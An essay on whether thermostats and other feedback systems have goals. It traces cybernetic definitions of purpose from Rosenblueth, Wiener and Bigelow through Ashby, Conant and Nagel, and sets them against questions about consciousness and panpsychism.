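# Goals Without Consciousness: Thermostats, Cybernetic Purpose and Neutrality About Panpsychism

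## What does it mean to say that a thermostat has a goal?

A room thermostat keeps the air near a temperature chosen by the user, called the set point, by switching a heater on and off. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and a dial or a stored number holds the set point, for instance 20 °C. A controller compares the two and turns the heater on when the room is colder than the set point. As the air warms, the controller keeps comparing them, and it turns the heater off once the difference is small enough to ignore. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* includes this tolerance in its description of a thermostat. If somebody opens a window and the room cools, the cycle starts again.

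Engineers say that a thermostat's goal is to hold the room at 20 °C. Householders go further and say that it wants the room at 20 °C, or that it thinks the room is cold. People first used such words about one another. For most of a century, philosophers, engineers and biologists have argued over whether this agential vocabulary, which includes "goal", "preference", "try" and "agent", applies strictly to a system that may have no mind. The modern argument starts with a paper by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, which became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined one kind of purpose in terms of feedback. By that definition, some machines, but not all, have purposes of their own. The question matters beyond heating, since a mammal also holds its body near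 one temperature while the weather changes.

Someone who says "it wants the room at 20 °C" may be making any of three claims.

The most modest meaning is about behaviour. Open windows and cold nights push the room's temperature away from 20 °C, and the thermostat's switching brings it back. Anyone with a thermometer can check this. A system is goal-directed in this sense if its behaviour centres on reaching or keeping some end state, although people disagree about exactly what qualifies.

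A bolder claim is that the thermostat has states about the world, such as a belief that the room is at 17 °C and a desire that it be at 20 °C. The sensor's reading does vary with the temperature, but so does the height of the mercury in a thermometer, and few people would say that mercury believes anything. Anyone who makes this claim has to explain how adding a set point and a switch turns a reading into a belief.

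The third claim is that the thermostat feels something, perhaps a faint discomfort in the cold and relief when the heater comes on. Temperature readings are not evidence for or against this. In ordinary talk, people don't separate the three claims, because all three are usually true of a person at the same time. For example, a person who wants a warmer room gets up to close the window, believes that the window is open, and feels cold.

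### Goals and functions

A goal is also different from a function. A goal is an end state that a system pursues, while a function is what a part or an artefact is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists two things that philosophers usually ask of an account of function. The account should distinguish real functions from lucky usefulness (noses hold up spectacles, but that is not what they are for), and it should allow for malfunction, so that a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

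A machine can have a function without having a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the example of a clock, which is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, although its movement is not directed toward any final condition. Their other example was the roulette wheel, whose makers want it to behave aimlessly, so its function requires it to have no goal.

Both notions apply to a thermostat. The heater's function is to warm air, and the goal of the whole system, if it has one, is to keep the room at 20 °C. If the sensor wire is cut, the functions remain, since the thermostat is still for regulating temperature, but its behaviour no longer centres on any temperature. Philosophers dispute which notion is more basic. Tugby argues in *Teleology* that functions ultimately depend on goals. Many philosophers of biology explain functions without mentioning goals, either by the history of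 natural selection that put a part where it is or by what the part contributes to the capacities of the whole.

### How a future state seemed to act on the present

Teleology is explanation by ends. Teleological explanations use phrases such as "in order to" or "for the sake of", as in "the turtle swims to the beach in order to lay its eggs" or "the heater comes on in order to warm the room". Plato traced the ends in nature to a divine craftsman who imposed them from outside, while Aristotle traced them to the natures of living things. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) credits the philosopher Christian Wolff with coining the word in a Latin treatise of 1728. Dresow and Love (2023) point out in *Teleonomy* that writers also use "teleology" for the phenomena that seem to call for such explanation.

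By the middle of the twentieth century the notion of purpose had a bad name among scientists, mainly because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. When somebody says that a turtle swims ashore in order to lay its eggs, the egg-laying seems to explain the swimming, even though it comes later. Read as a causal claim, the sentence makes a future event responsible for a present movement, and that event may never happen, since a predator may take the turtle in the shallows. Spinoza had already complained in the seventeenth century that the doctrine of final causes "turns Nature completely upside down", because it treats causes as effects and effects as causes. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) quote him at the start of *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, their attempt to rebuild the idea, and agree that backward causation did much to discredit it. Rosenblueth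 and colleagues gave the same diagnosis in 1943, and regretted that scientists had rejected the notion of purpose along with the impossible cause.

It is less clear that anyone important ever held the doctrine. On Dresow and Love's reading, Aristotle carefully distinguished the reason a thing exists from whatever produces it, and never claimed that ends produce events. They also think it is a myth that the Scientific Revolution removed teleology from science. Robert Boyle, who openly opposed Aristotle's philosophy, kept writing about final causes and located them in God's plan for a mechanical world.

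Backward causation, in which a cause comes after its effect, was one of four charges against teleological notions that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. People also suspected these notions of bringing in a special life-force, like the "entelechy" that the embryologist Hans Driesch used to explain how embryos develop. For both reasons, the notions looked incompatible with mechanistic explanation, which was the third charge. The fourth was that they seemed to attribute minds to things that have none.

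A stored set point removes the difficulty about time because the heater is controlled by the dial's present position, which somebody set before the heater came on. The future warm room does not cause the heater to run. If a window stays open all night and the room never reaches 20 °C, the dial, sensor and comparison still keep the heater running. This could not happen if the heater needed the room's reaching 20 °C as its cause.

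Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, treat this as the classic cybernetic solution to the paradox. It also removes the need for a life-force, since ordinary physics accounts for everything in the device. But the solution works for the turtle only if something in the animal serves the same function as the dial, and biologists still have to find out what that is.

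### The word "teleonomy"

In 1958, in a chapter mostly about adaptation, the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested calling all end-directed systems "teleonomic". Some of his colleagues were writing that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, to avoid writing that it came ashore to lay them. Pittendrigh thought this caution was mistaken, because describing a mechanism as directed toward an end does not mean that the end operates the mechanism. He wanted the term to make clear that such descriptions involved no commitment to final causes of the supposedly Aristotelian kind. In a later letter to Mayr, part of which appears in The Information Philosopher's *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, he explained that he had wanted a word for the "end-directedness of a perfectly respectable mechanistic system". He had avoided "teleology" because it implied that the end was causally effective in the machine's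 current operation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cybernetic account of purpose inspired the term, which explains the talk of machines. Its supporters then used feedback mechanisms to explain how organisms behave in an end-directed way, and natural selection to explain why organisms contain such mechanisms.

Teleonomy is end-directedness that natural causes produce, and many biologists use the word for behaving as if one had a goal. Its users never quite agreed on a more specific meaning. Mayr restricted it to processes that run on a program, above all a genetic one, which he proposed as the turtle's dial. He thought a bird that sets off on migration acts purposefully because it carries such a program, whereas evolution has no program and so pursues nothing. George C. Williams used "teleonomy" for the study of what traits are for. The molecular biologist Jacques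 Monod used it for the property, common to all living beings, of having a purpose or project.

Dresow and Love conclude that teleonomy is an amorphous and arguably unnecessary concept, roughly a synonym for goal-directedness. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, more harshly, call it a way of avoiding the problem of teleology. Both seem fair criticisms of how the word has been used, but neither shows that Pittendrigh's distinction was wrong. One can describe what a system's behaviour tends towards without settling what explains the tendency. *Living Control Systems*, an article on honeybee behaviour, still uses "teleonomic" for behaviour that feedback loops explain.

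### Experience, and who might have it

A thermostat's set point explains how a present state can steer behaviour toward a later one, but not whether the device has a mind. It therefore leaves unanswered Mayr's fourth objection, that talk of goals attributes minds to things that have none. The most contested part of having a mind is experience.

A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is "something it is like" to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Tasting coffee counts, and so would the faintest sensation in a worm, if worms have any. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, separated the question of why there is any experience at all, now known as the hard problem, from more tractable questions about the mind. In the passage that the MIT Open Learning Library reprints, he grants that experience arises from a physical basis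 and asks why physical processing should give rise to an inner life. Describing every step by which a brain registers cold and moves a hand to the window would not answer this question. Nearly everyone agrees that human beings have experience, but there is no agreed way to find out whether a thermostat does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* defines panpsychism as the view that mentality is fundamental and ubiquitous in nature, where "mentality" in present-day philosophy nearly always means experience. On the usual version, experience grows simpler from humans to horses to mice, and so on down to the basic constituents of matter, perhaps electrons and quarks. A panpsychist can still say that some objects, such as rocks, have no experience even though their smallest parts do.

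Panpsychism is easy to confuse with two other views. One is animism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animism* describes as taking particular trees, rivers, mountains or animals to be persons with whom people can have social relations. Panpsychists claim only that the basic stuff of the world has some mentality, not that any of it is a person. The other is the view that all matter is intelligent, or has something like thought or reason. In Carlos Montemayor's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Panpsychism* mention, attention and rationality are ubiquitous instead of consciousness. Panpsychists usually attribute to an electron only an experience too simple to contain a thought.

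### Four combinations

Pursuing a goal and having experience seem to be different properties, so there are four possible combinations. The table gives a candidate for each.

| | Has experience | Has no experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Goal-directed** | A cat running to intercept a mouse. This is the least disputed placement. | A room thermostat. Some critics say the goal belongs to its designer or user, and some philosophers doubt that anything without experience can have a goal. |
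| **Not goal-directed** | An electron, if panpsychists are right. Their opponents deny that it has any experience. | A clock. Panpsychists can accept this for the clock as a whole, but they hold that its smallest parts have experience. |

The entries concern whole objects, which matters most for the thermostat. Panpsychism alone does not put a thermostat or a rock in the left-hand column, because a panpsychist would also need a principle about when small experiences add up to a larger one.

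It is hardest to find an example of something that has experience but no goal. An electron may be one if panpsychism is true. If panpsychism is false, there may be no examples, or there may be a more ordinary one. A person lost in an idle daydream has experience and isn't pursuing anything in particular, but their body is still keeping its temperature near 37 °C, so even this person is not clearly without a goal.

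### Strict, useful, neutral

*Goal attributions in biology* asks whether statements about goals are literally true and, if not, whether they are a bias that science should get rid of or a valuable aid to thought. Both questions apply to the thermostat, and the hard problem adds a third.

The term "goal-directed" would be strict if it came with a test that a thermostat passes and a clock fails, and if the result did not depend on who was observing the machine or how they felt about it.

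A strict definition of "goal" may not be useful. Even if the word were defined precisely, engineers and biologists might learn nothing by using it that they could not learn from the wiring diagram. Loose language can also be useful, as when people plan their days by the sunrise even though the sun does not literally rise.

Another question is whether we can say that a thermostat has a goal without taking a position on whether it has experiences. If we can, the truth of "the thermostat's goal is 20 °C" doesn't depend on the answer to the hard problem of consciousness, and a heating engineer can say it without a view on whether electrons have experiences. If we can't, everyone who says it has taken a side about minds, probably without noticing.

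## How did cybernetics define purpose?

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to climb, so the gun has to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Their device was meant to predict that position from tracking data. The project failed, but Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* credits it with turning Wiener's attention to negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and an intended one drives action to close it. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* explains that the problem called for feedback because a gun has to keep correcting its own aim while the aircraft moves.

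Their co-author, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, had worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon, who studied how the body keeps its temperature and blood pressure steady. Devices with feedback were already more than two thousand years old. *The Engineering of Purpose* starts their history with a water clock built in the third century BC by Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria. The clock had a mechanism that kept its water level constant, much as the float in a toilet tank does. The chapter presents the 1943 paper as the first to clearly link such devices to animal behaviour. This probably gives the paper too much credit, since Asaro counts at least three independent discoveries of the same ideas, and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published his in 1940.

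### Dividing up behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues arrived at purpose by dividing behaviour into two classes, then dividing one of those classes again. They started with any object that one can distinguish from its surroundings. Its output is any change it produces in those surroundings, its input is any outside event that alters it, and its behaviour is any change in it relative to its surroundings. Because these definitions leave out the object's internal structure, they could apply the same analysis to cats and torpedoes, although, as they pointed out, organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids and machines mostly of metal.

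"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes behaviour as active if the object itself is the source of the energy, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive. So is a soaring bird, because it only steers energy that stays in the air. Whether a thermostat is active depends on where one draws the boundary of the object, and the paper gives no rule for drawing it. The box on the wall is passive, like the bird, because it controls energy that remains outside it. If the object also includes the boiler and its tank of oil, the behaviour is active.

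"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise purposeless, or random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. For a torpedo that homes on ships, the goal is contact with a hull. A clock and a roulette wheel have no such final condition, although "random" is an odd word for a clock's behaviour. A gun has none either. People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun works just as well when fired at nothing in particular.

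Rosenblueth and colleagues divided purposeful behaviour again, according to whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. Engineers used "feedback" for any return of output to input, including the positive feedback in some amplifiers, which adds to the incoming signal without correcting it. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant only negative feedback, in which the object's present distance from the goal controls what it does next. A homing torpedo is guided this way, but a snake's strike at a frog is not, because the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles. They called purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it used negative feedback. Teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism, since a homing torpedo can be deterministic.

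The last division separates behaviour that predicts from behaviour that doesn't. An amoeba follows the source of a stimulus, while a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is about to be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the cat's behaviour first-order prediction, because the cat extrapolates one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two paths, the target's and the stone's, and shooting with a bow takes a still higher order of prediction. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because smell gives it information about place but not time. The paper suggests that other mammals might be limited to low orders of prediction, and that this might explain part of the difference between them and human beings.

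Their most interesting use of the scheme was medical. A machine chasing a moving light might overshoot it, swing back to correct the error, overshoot further, and keep missing in wider and wider swings. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, show no obvious disturbance of movement at rest. But when a doctor asks one of them to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. An analogy between one clinical test and one imaginary machine is weak evidence for this, but physiologists could check the claim, and definitions don't usually lead to claims that can be checked.

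### A loop with numbers in it

The thermostat in the previous section switches its heater fully on or off. The mathematics is simpler for a heater whose output grows in proportion to the gap between the set point and the room. Let T be the temperature of the room, Tout the temperature outside and r the set point. Then

dT/dt = −a(T − Tout) + g(r − T)

The left side is how fast the room warms, in degrees per hour. The term with *a* is the heat that leaks through the walls, and the term with *g* is the heat from the heater. In this example, a = 0.2 per hour, g = 1.8 per hour and r = 20 °C.

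The temperature stops changing when the heater exactly replaces the leak, which happens at

T = (a·Tout + g·r) / (a + g)

At 0 °C outside, this gives (0 + 36)/2 = 18 °C. If the outside temperature falls to −10 °C, it gives (−2 + 36)/2 = 17 °C.

With 18 °C indoors and 0 °C outside, the heater was supplying 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 degrees per hour. Without feedback, it would stay at that output when the outside temperature fell to −10 °C as before, and the room would cool until 0.2 × (T + 10) = 3.6, which gives T = 8 °C. That is a drop of ten degrees, compared with one degree with feedback. The room also settles faster with feedback, covering about 63% of the way to its new temperature in half an hour, or 1/(a + g), instead of five hours, or 1/a.

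But the room with feedback never reaches 20 °C. The heater's output is proportional to the gap, so at 20 °C it would give no heat and the room would begin to cool. The temperature settles where the gap is just large enough for the heater to replace the heat being lost. This error is a(r − Tout)/(a + g), which is 2 degrees on the milder day and 3 on the colder one. A stronger response shrinks the error, to only 0.2 degrees when g = 19.8 and it is 0 °C outside, but no finite *g* removes it. In a real house, sensors and radiators also respond late, so a very strong response to an old reading makes the temperature swing back and forth like the patient's glass.

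The leftover error is a problem for the 1943 wording. If the goal is the final condition that the object reaches, this heater's goal is 18 °C on one day and 17 °C on the next. Engineers and people who set thermostats instead take the goal to be the value from which the controller measures its error, which is 20 °C on both days even though the room never reaches it.

They also know how to get rid of the error. Under integral control, the controller adds up the gap over time and drives the heater partly by the running total:

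heater output = g(r − T) + k∫(r − T)dt

While the room is colder than 20 °C, the total grows, and the heater's output grows with it. The total stops changing only when the gap is zero, so the system can hold steady only at 20 °C. The total alone then sets the heater's output, which is 4 degrees per hour when it is 0 °C outside and 6 when it is −10 °C.

With the running total, the temperature overshoots and swings around 20 °C before settling if *k* is larger than (a + g)²/4, which is 1 here. The room also settles at exactly 20 °C only if the outside temperature is steady. If the outside temperature keeps falling by one degree an hour, the room stays a/k degrees below the set point, or 0.2 degrees with k = 1. Once the room has settled, the running total equals a(r − Tout)/k, so anyone who knows the constants can use it to calculate the outside temperature, even though the controller has no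 outdoor sensor.

### The homeostat

All of this assumes somebody wired the loop correctly. If an electrician crosses two wires so that the heater weakens as the room gets colder, the feedback is positive, and a room that is slightly too cold gets even colder. A loop with fixed wiring can't correct this.

As Asaro explains it, Ashby's theory of 1940 described a mechanism with certain "essential variables" that must stay within a range, as body temperature must in an animal. When one of them leaves its range, the mechanism randomly changes other variables that it controls until the essential variables are back in range. In 1947 Ashby built an analogue computer, the homeostat, to demonstrate the idea. Its four interconnected units searched for a pattern of electrical currents in which the whole ensemble could withstand outside disturbances. Because the units acted on one another, a setting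 worked for one unit only if the other three could also come to rest.

Suppose the badly wired heater had such a mechanism, with limits at 15 °C and 25 °C. When the room cools below 15 °C, a switch reconnects the wires at random. If the new arrangement is no better, the temperature stays out of range and the switch moves again. Eventually it reaches an arrangement with negative feedback, the room warms up, and the switching stops. The device now has two loops, a fast one that acts on the temperature and a slow one that changes the fast one's wiring. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, it can correct a fault in its own wiring without anyone having to identify the fault.

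In a passage that *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* reproduces, Ashby claimed that genes can provide a mechanism which "will inevitably tend to adapt" to whatever environment acts on it. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a random search succeeds only if the machine can reach an arrangement that works. The search may also take a long time. If one arrangement in a thousand works, the machine needs a thousand tries on average, and an animal whose temperature has left its safe range may not have that long. The homeostat also searched only for ways to stay within the limits Ashby had built in, and never revised those limits.

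### Must a good regulator be a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) turned from building regulators to proving what any regulator must be like. They began by ranking two ways of regulating, and called control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". A controller driven by error can act only after an error occurs, so some variation always remains, whereas a controller that senses the cause of a disturbance can act before an error occurs. Their example was a cow. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the body produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past, the skin senses the cold and the temperature in the brain rises without falling first.

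That verdict needs a qualification. If the heated room's controller has an outdoor sensor and sets the heater to a(r − Tout), a room that starts at 20 °C stays at exactly 20 °C in any weather, without first dipping. But this works only if the value of *a* is correct. If somebody leaves a window open and the leak doubles to 0.4, then at 0 °C outside the heater still supplies 4 degrees per hour and the room sinks to 10 °C. Under the same conditions the simple feedback loop holds it at about 16.4 °C, with no information about the window. Control by cause is better when the assumptions about the house built into the controller are correct, which raises the question of whether good control requires a model.

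The theorem concerns a system whose events S occur with fixed probabilities, and a regulator that responds with events R. The system's event and the regulator's response together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as small as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter, and is zero when the same outcome always occurs. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from S to R, so it always responds to the event s with h(s).

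To prove this, suppose that in some situation an optimal regulator sometimes responds in a way that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes in a way that leads to a different outcome, z₂. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in the direction that makes the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Every response an optimal regulator makes in a given situation must therefore lead to the same outcome. One can then keep a single response for each situation without changing the outcomes, which gives a mapping from situations to responses.

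The title claims much more than this. Suppose a house has two identical heaters and a controller that tosses a coin to decide which one to switch on. The temperature is the same either way, so no controller does better, but the choice of heater is not a function of anything in the house. Conant and Ashby recognized that an optimal regulator need not be a model, and called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". That is a reasonable description of the coin-tossing controller, but it means that "every" in the title should be "the simplest".

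"Model" also has a weak meaning here. The mapping h may assign the same response to every situation, so even a regulator that always does the same thing can count as a model of its surroundings. The proof doesn't require the regulator to contain anything that represents the system or predicts what it will do next. Even "good" is doubtful, since the theorem equates good regulation with low entropy, and a house that stays at 5 °C all winter has an entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby drew the corollary that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. Brains may well do so, but it doesn't follow from this theorem. Conant and Ashby had remarked that "model" has so many definitions that adjusting them could make almost any such assertion true.

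Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, openly adjusted the definition and proved a theorem that covers every good regulator. They considered an agent and an environment that affect each other in steps. At each step, the agent's internal state fixes its action, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. An observer chooses a "good set" G of combined states of agent and environment, such as those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R of states that the system never leaves once in it.

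The observer can derive something like beliefs from R. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that R pairs with it, and treats these as the states the agent takes to be possible. For these beliefs to change sensibly, the new list after an action and a reading must include every environment state that the old list and the reading leave open. It may include others, which amounts to forgetting. Virgo and colleagues proved that the lists derived from R always satisfy this condition. They also derived the agent's goals from G in the same way, and proved that an agent is a good regulator exactly when its attributed beliefs always imply that its attributed goals are met.

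A crude thermostat illustrates the construction. It switches the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it alone. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree per step with it off. The temperature then cycles through 19, 20, 21 and 20 °C. At the start of each step, the room is at 19 °C or 20 °C if the heater is on, and at 20 °C or 21 °C if it is off. So an observer may say that when the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 °C or 20 °C, and that it updates this belief correctly.

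This means little, because the attributed beliefs are just the set R in another notation, as Virgo and colleagues pointed out. Their theorem applies equally to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes, however complicated the environment. They called such a model trivial and doubted that anyone should take it seriously. At the other extreme, a detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on every new clue. Most regulators of interest lie between the two. Virgo and colleagues therefore rejected Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always begin by building a model.

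### "May be interpreted" and "intrinsically purposeful"

In the 2025 theorem an observer decides what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it is doing it. The 1943 paper is less clear about who decides. Purposeful behaviour there is behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which suggests that the purpose depends partly on the interpreter. A page later, though, some machines are "intrinsically purposeful", and the homing torpedo is the example. If the purpose is intrinsic to the torpedo, it should be there whether or not anyone interprets it. (The philosopher Hans Jonas later objected that a machine of this kind serves a purpose without having one.)

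The paper is also inconsistent about feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet in the same paragraph they described a class of purposeful behaviour without it. Their explanation that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" doesn't resolve the inconsistency. The snake meets that condition because it sees the frog before it strikes, but that glance corrects no error during the strike, so it isn't negative feedback as they defined the term. Another of their examples, a machine that somebody sets to hit a lamp although it is insensitive to light, doesn't meet even that condition. The person who aimed the machine saw the lamp, but the machine never receives a signal from it.

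"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" includes a passage about people that fits poorly with its overall method. It bases the concept of purpose on the awareness of "voluntary activity". Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth, but does not choose which muscles to contract or in what order. The paper therefore calls the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact" rather than a matter of arbitrary interpretation. It also uses this idea to explain why experiments on the motor regions of the brain had revealed so little about voluntary action. On this account, stimulating those regions activates the output pathways without setting off a purpose.

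It is strange for a behaviouristic definition to rest on awareness, which is neither an input nor an output. On one reading, people discover purpose in themselves and then extend the word to torpedoes by analogy, so torpedoes do not literally have purposes. On another reading, awareness is only how people first come across a kind of physical organisation that torpedoes also have. The phrase "physiological fact" and the comparison between the patient's hand and an unsteady machine both favour the second reading, but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not state it explicitly. The paper concedes that its definition of purposeful behaviour is relatively vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept as useful.

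### Taylor's objections

Seven years later, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) examined the definitions one at a time and argued that they were far too broad. *Philosophy of Science* printed his paper in its October issue, along with a reply by two of the three authors and his rejoinder. Taylor objected that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The authors also had not defined the "correlation" that an object reaches with its goal. In the ordinary sense of the word, almost any two things are correlated, because they need only stand in some mutual relation.

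His most damaging example was the compass needle. A needle pushed away from north swings back, so north can easily be described as its goal. In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object", but they made a concession about the needle. In their answer, quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, they classed its behaviour as passive but accepted that it seemed desirable to regard its motion as purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. This was a substantial concession, because the 1943 scheme had made purposeful behaviour a subdivision of active behaviour, which ruled out a passive needle with a purpose.

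*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* offers a better defence than the one they gave. The magnetic field alone determines where a compass needle comes to rest, whereas a feedback device responds to the relation between a signal and a reference value inside it. In a room at 19 °C, a thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heater on, but the same thermostat set to 18 °C leaves it off. A compass has no equivalent of this setting. The distinction seems sound, but it depends on a reference stored inside the device, and the 1943 definitions deliberately excluded internal workings.

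Rosenblueth and Wiener's best argument was a thought experiment, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering instead of a human being. For many purposes it would make none. Either way, the car turns when the man turns, a barrier would stop it, and the man should dodge it in the same direction. We can use feedback to explain how the car keeps following him without asking what, if anything, is going on in a driver's mind.

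The example proves less about the word "purpose". It assumes that the car has the clear purpose of running the man down, which is what Taylor wanted proved. Nobody had denied that two cars can behave alike. A critic who thinks that purpose requires a wish to kill the man can accept the whole analysis of the steering and still say that such a wish is present in only one of the cars. Taylor's reply was similar. He accepted the complaint that he had never said what he meant by purpose, and gave an account that used "belief" and "desire", though in a sense broad enough that a man who sits down without thinking believes the chair will hold him.

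Taylor's worry about the compass also applies to the heated room. With the outside temperature steady at 0 °C, the equation for the simple feedback loop reduces to dT/dt = −2(T − 18). If the heater stays off, the equation becomes dT/dt = −0.2(T − 0), which has the same form. Each room returns to its own resting temperature after a disturbance, as a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl, but few people would say that the unheated room has the goal of being at 0 °C.

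## What separates pursuing a goal from merely ending up somewhere?

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl eventually comes to rest at the bottom. If somebody flicks it up the side, it rolls back. It does this as reliably as a thermostat brings a room back to 20 °C, but hardly anyone would say that the marble has a goal. A good test of goal-directedness should include the thermostat and exclude the marble.

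Pursuing a goal is hard to distinguish mathematically from merely ending up somewhere. When a marble of weight W is a small distance x from the bottom of a bowl whose curve has radius R, the bowl pushes it back with a force of about −(W/R)x. This force grows in proportion to the gap, as the heater's output did in the previous section.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives two reasons not to say that the marble has a goal. The first, which Ernest Nagel had already pointed out, is that almost every process would then count as goal-directed, so the term would distinguish nothing. The second is that some faulty systems would no longer count as faulty. If a thermostat's sensor reads three degrees too low, the device holds the room at 23 °C as steadily as a good one holds it at 20 °C. If a system's goal is whatever state it keeps returning to, this thermostat isn't faulty and just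 has a different goal.

### Plasticity and persistence

In 1953 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed plasticity as the mark of goal-directed behaviour, by which he meant movement toward a goal under a variety of circumstances, as Lee and McShea (2020) explain in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. A student shows plasticity when she walks to the lecture hall from the dining hall one day and from her dormitory the next. So does a thermostat, which can warm a room to 20 °C from 12 °C or 17 °C. But the marble also reaches the bottom from any point on the side, so plasticity alone does not distinguish it from the student or the thermostat.

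In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff required more than reaching the same end from different starting points. A system's behavior must also vary with its circumstances so that the two together bring about the goal, a match he called directive correlation. If a ship turns left, a homing torpedo's rudder moves to follow it, and the same movement would have been wrong if the ship had turned right. But a bowl's push on a marble also matches the circumstances, since a flick to the left produces a push to the right. Excluding the marble requires a reason not to count that push as a response.

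Nagel kept plasticity and added persistence, the tendency to return to the path toward an end after a disturbance. A torpedo is persistent if it turns toward a passing pod of whales and then resumes its course to the ship. The marble is persistent too, so Nagel needed a further condition.

### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent of one another, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. The marble seems to fail this test because its weight and its distance from the bottom of the bowl determine how hard the bowl pushes it. A thermostat seems to meet the requirement, since a room at 15 °C is compatible with the heater being on or off, as anyone can confirm by disconnecting a wire.

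But Nagel didn't make clear which variables he meant, and Bedau tries the possibilities in turn. If at least two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because gravity acts on the bob and temperature changes the length of the band. But varying a pendulum's length doesn't give it a goal. If there must instead be two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back to the middle.

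Requiring the parts of a goal-directed system to work together would exclude gravity and the magnet, but it would also exclude the system that holds the water content of a mammal's blood near 90%, which everybody wants to count as goal-directed. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and each responds only to the blood, so they are no more coordinated with each other than gravity is with the magnet.

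The most natural reading is that the disturbance must be independent of the correction. This excludes the marble, but it also excludes the thermostat once the wire is reconnected, because a thermostat's purpose is to make the heater's output depend on how cold the room is.

In 1977 Nagel answered this criticism by setting aside any dependence that the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a device on a steam engine whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because the linkage, rather than a law of nature, connects the two.

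Bedau replies that one can also dismantle a bowl. If someone slices off its sides, nothing pushes a displaced marble back toward the middle. The comparison isn't perfect, because the unhitched governor still has arms that can stand at the wrong spread, while the ruined bowl has no restoring push left. But Bedau seems right about the main point, because the bowl's shape, like the linkage, depends on how someone made it, and the same bowl turned upside down would send the marble away from the middle.

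Nagel also thought the ball in the bowl lacked an internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another. Mayr similarly distinguished processes that run on a program from "teleomatic" ones, which follow only natural laws. Both proposals fit most people's intuitions, but complexity alone can't be what matters. Bedau imagines a pendulum on a rubber band whose temperature depends on how many vehicles are crossing the Golden Gate Bridge. He adds a balloon, a second pendulum and an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. Although the causes are now very indirect, the pendulum still isn't trying to do anything.

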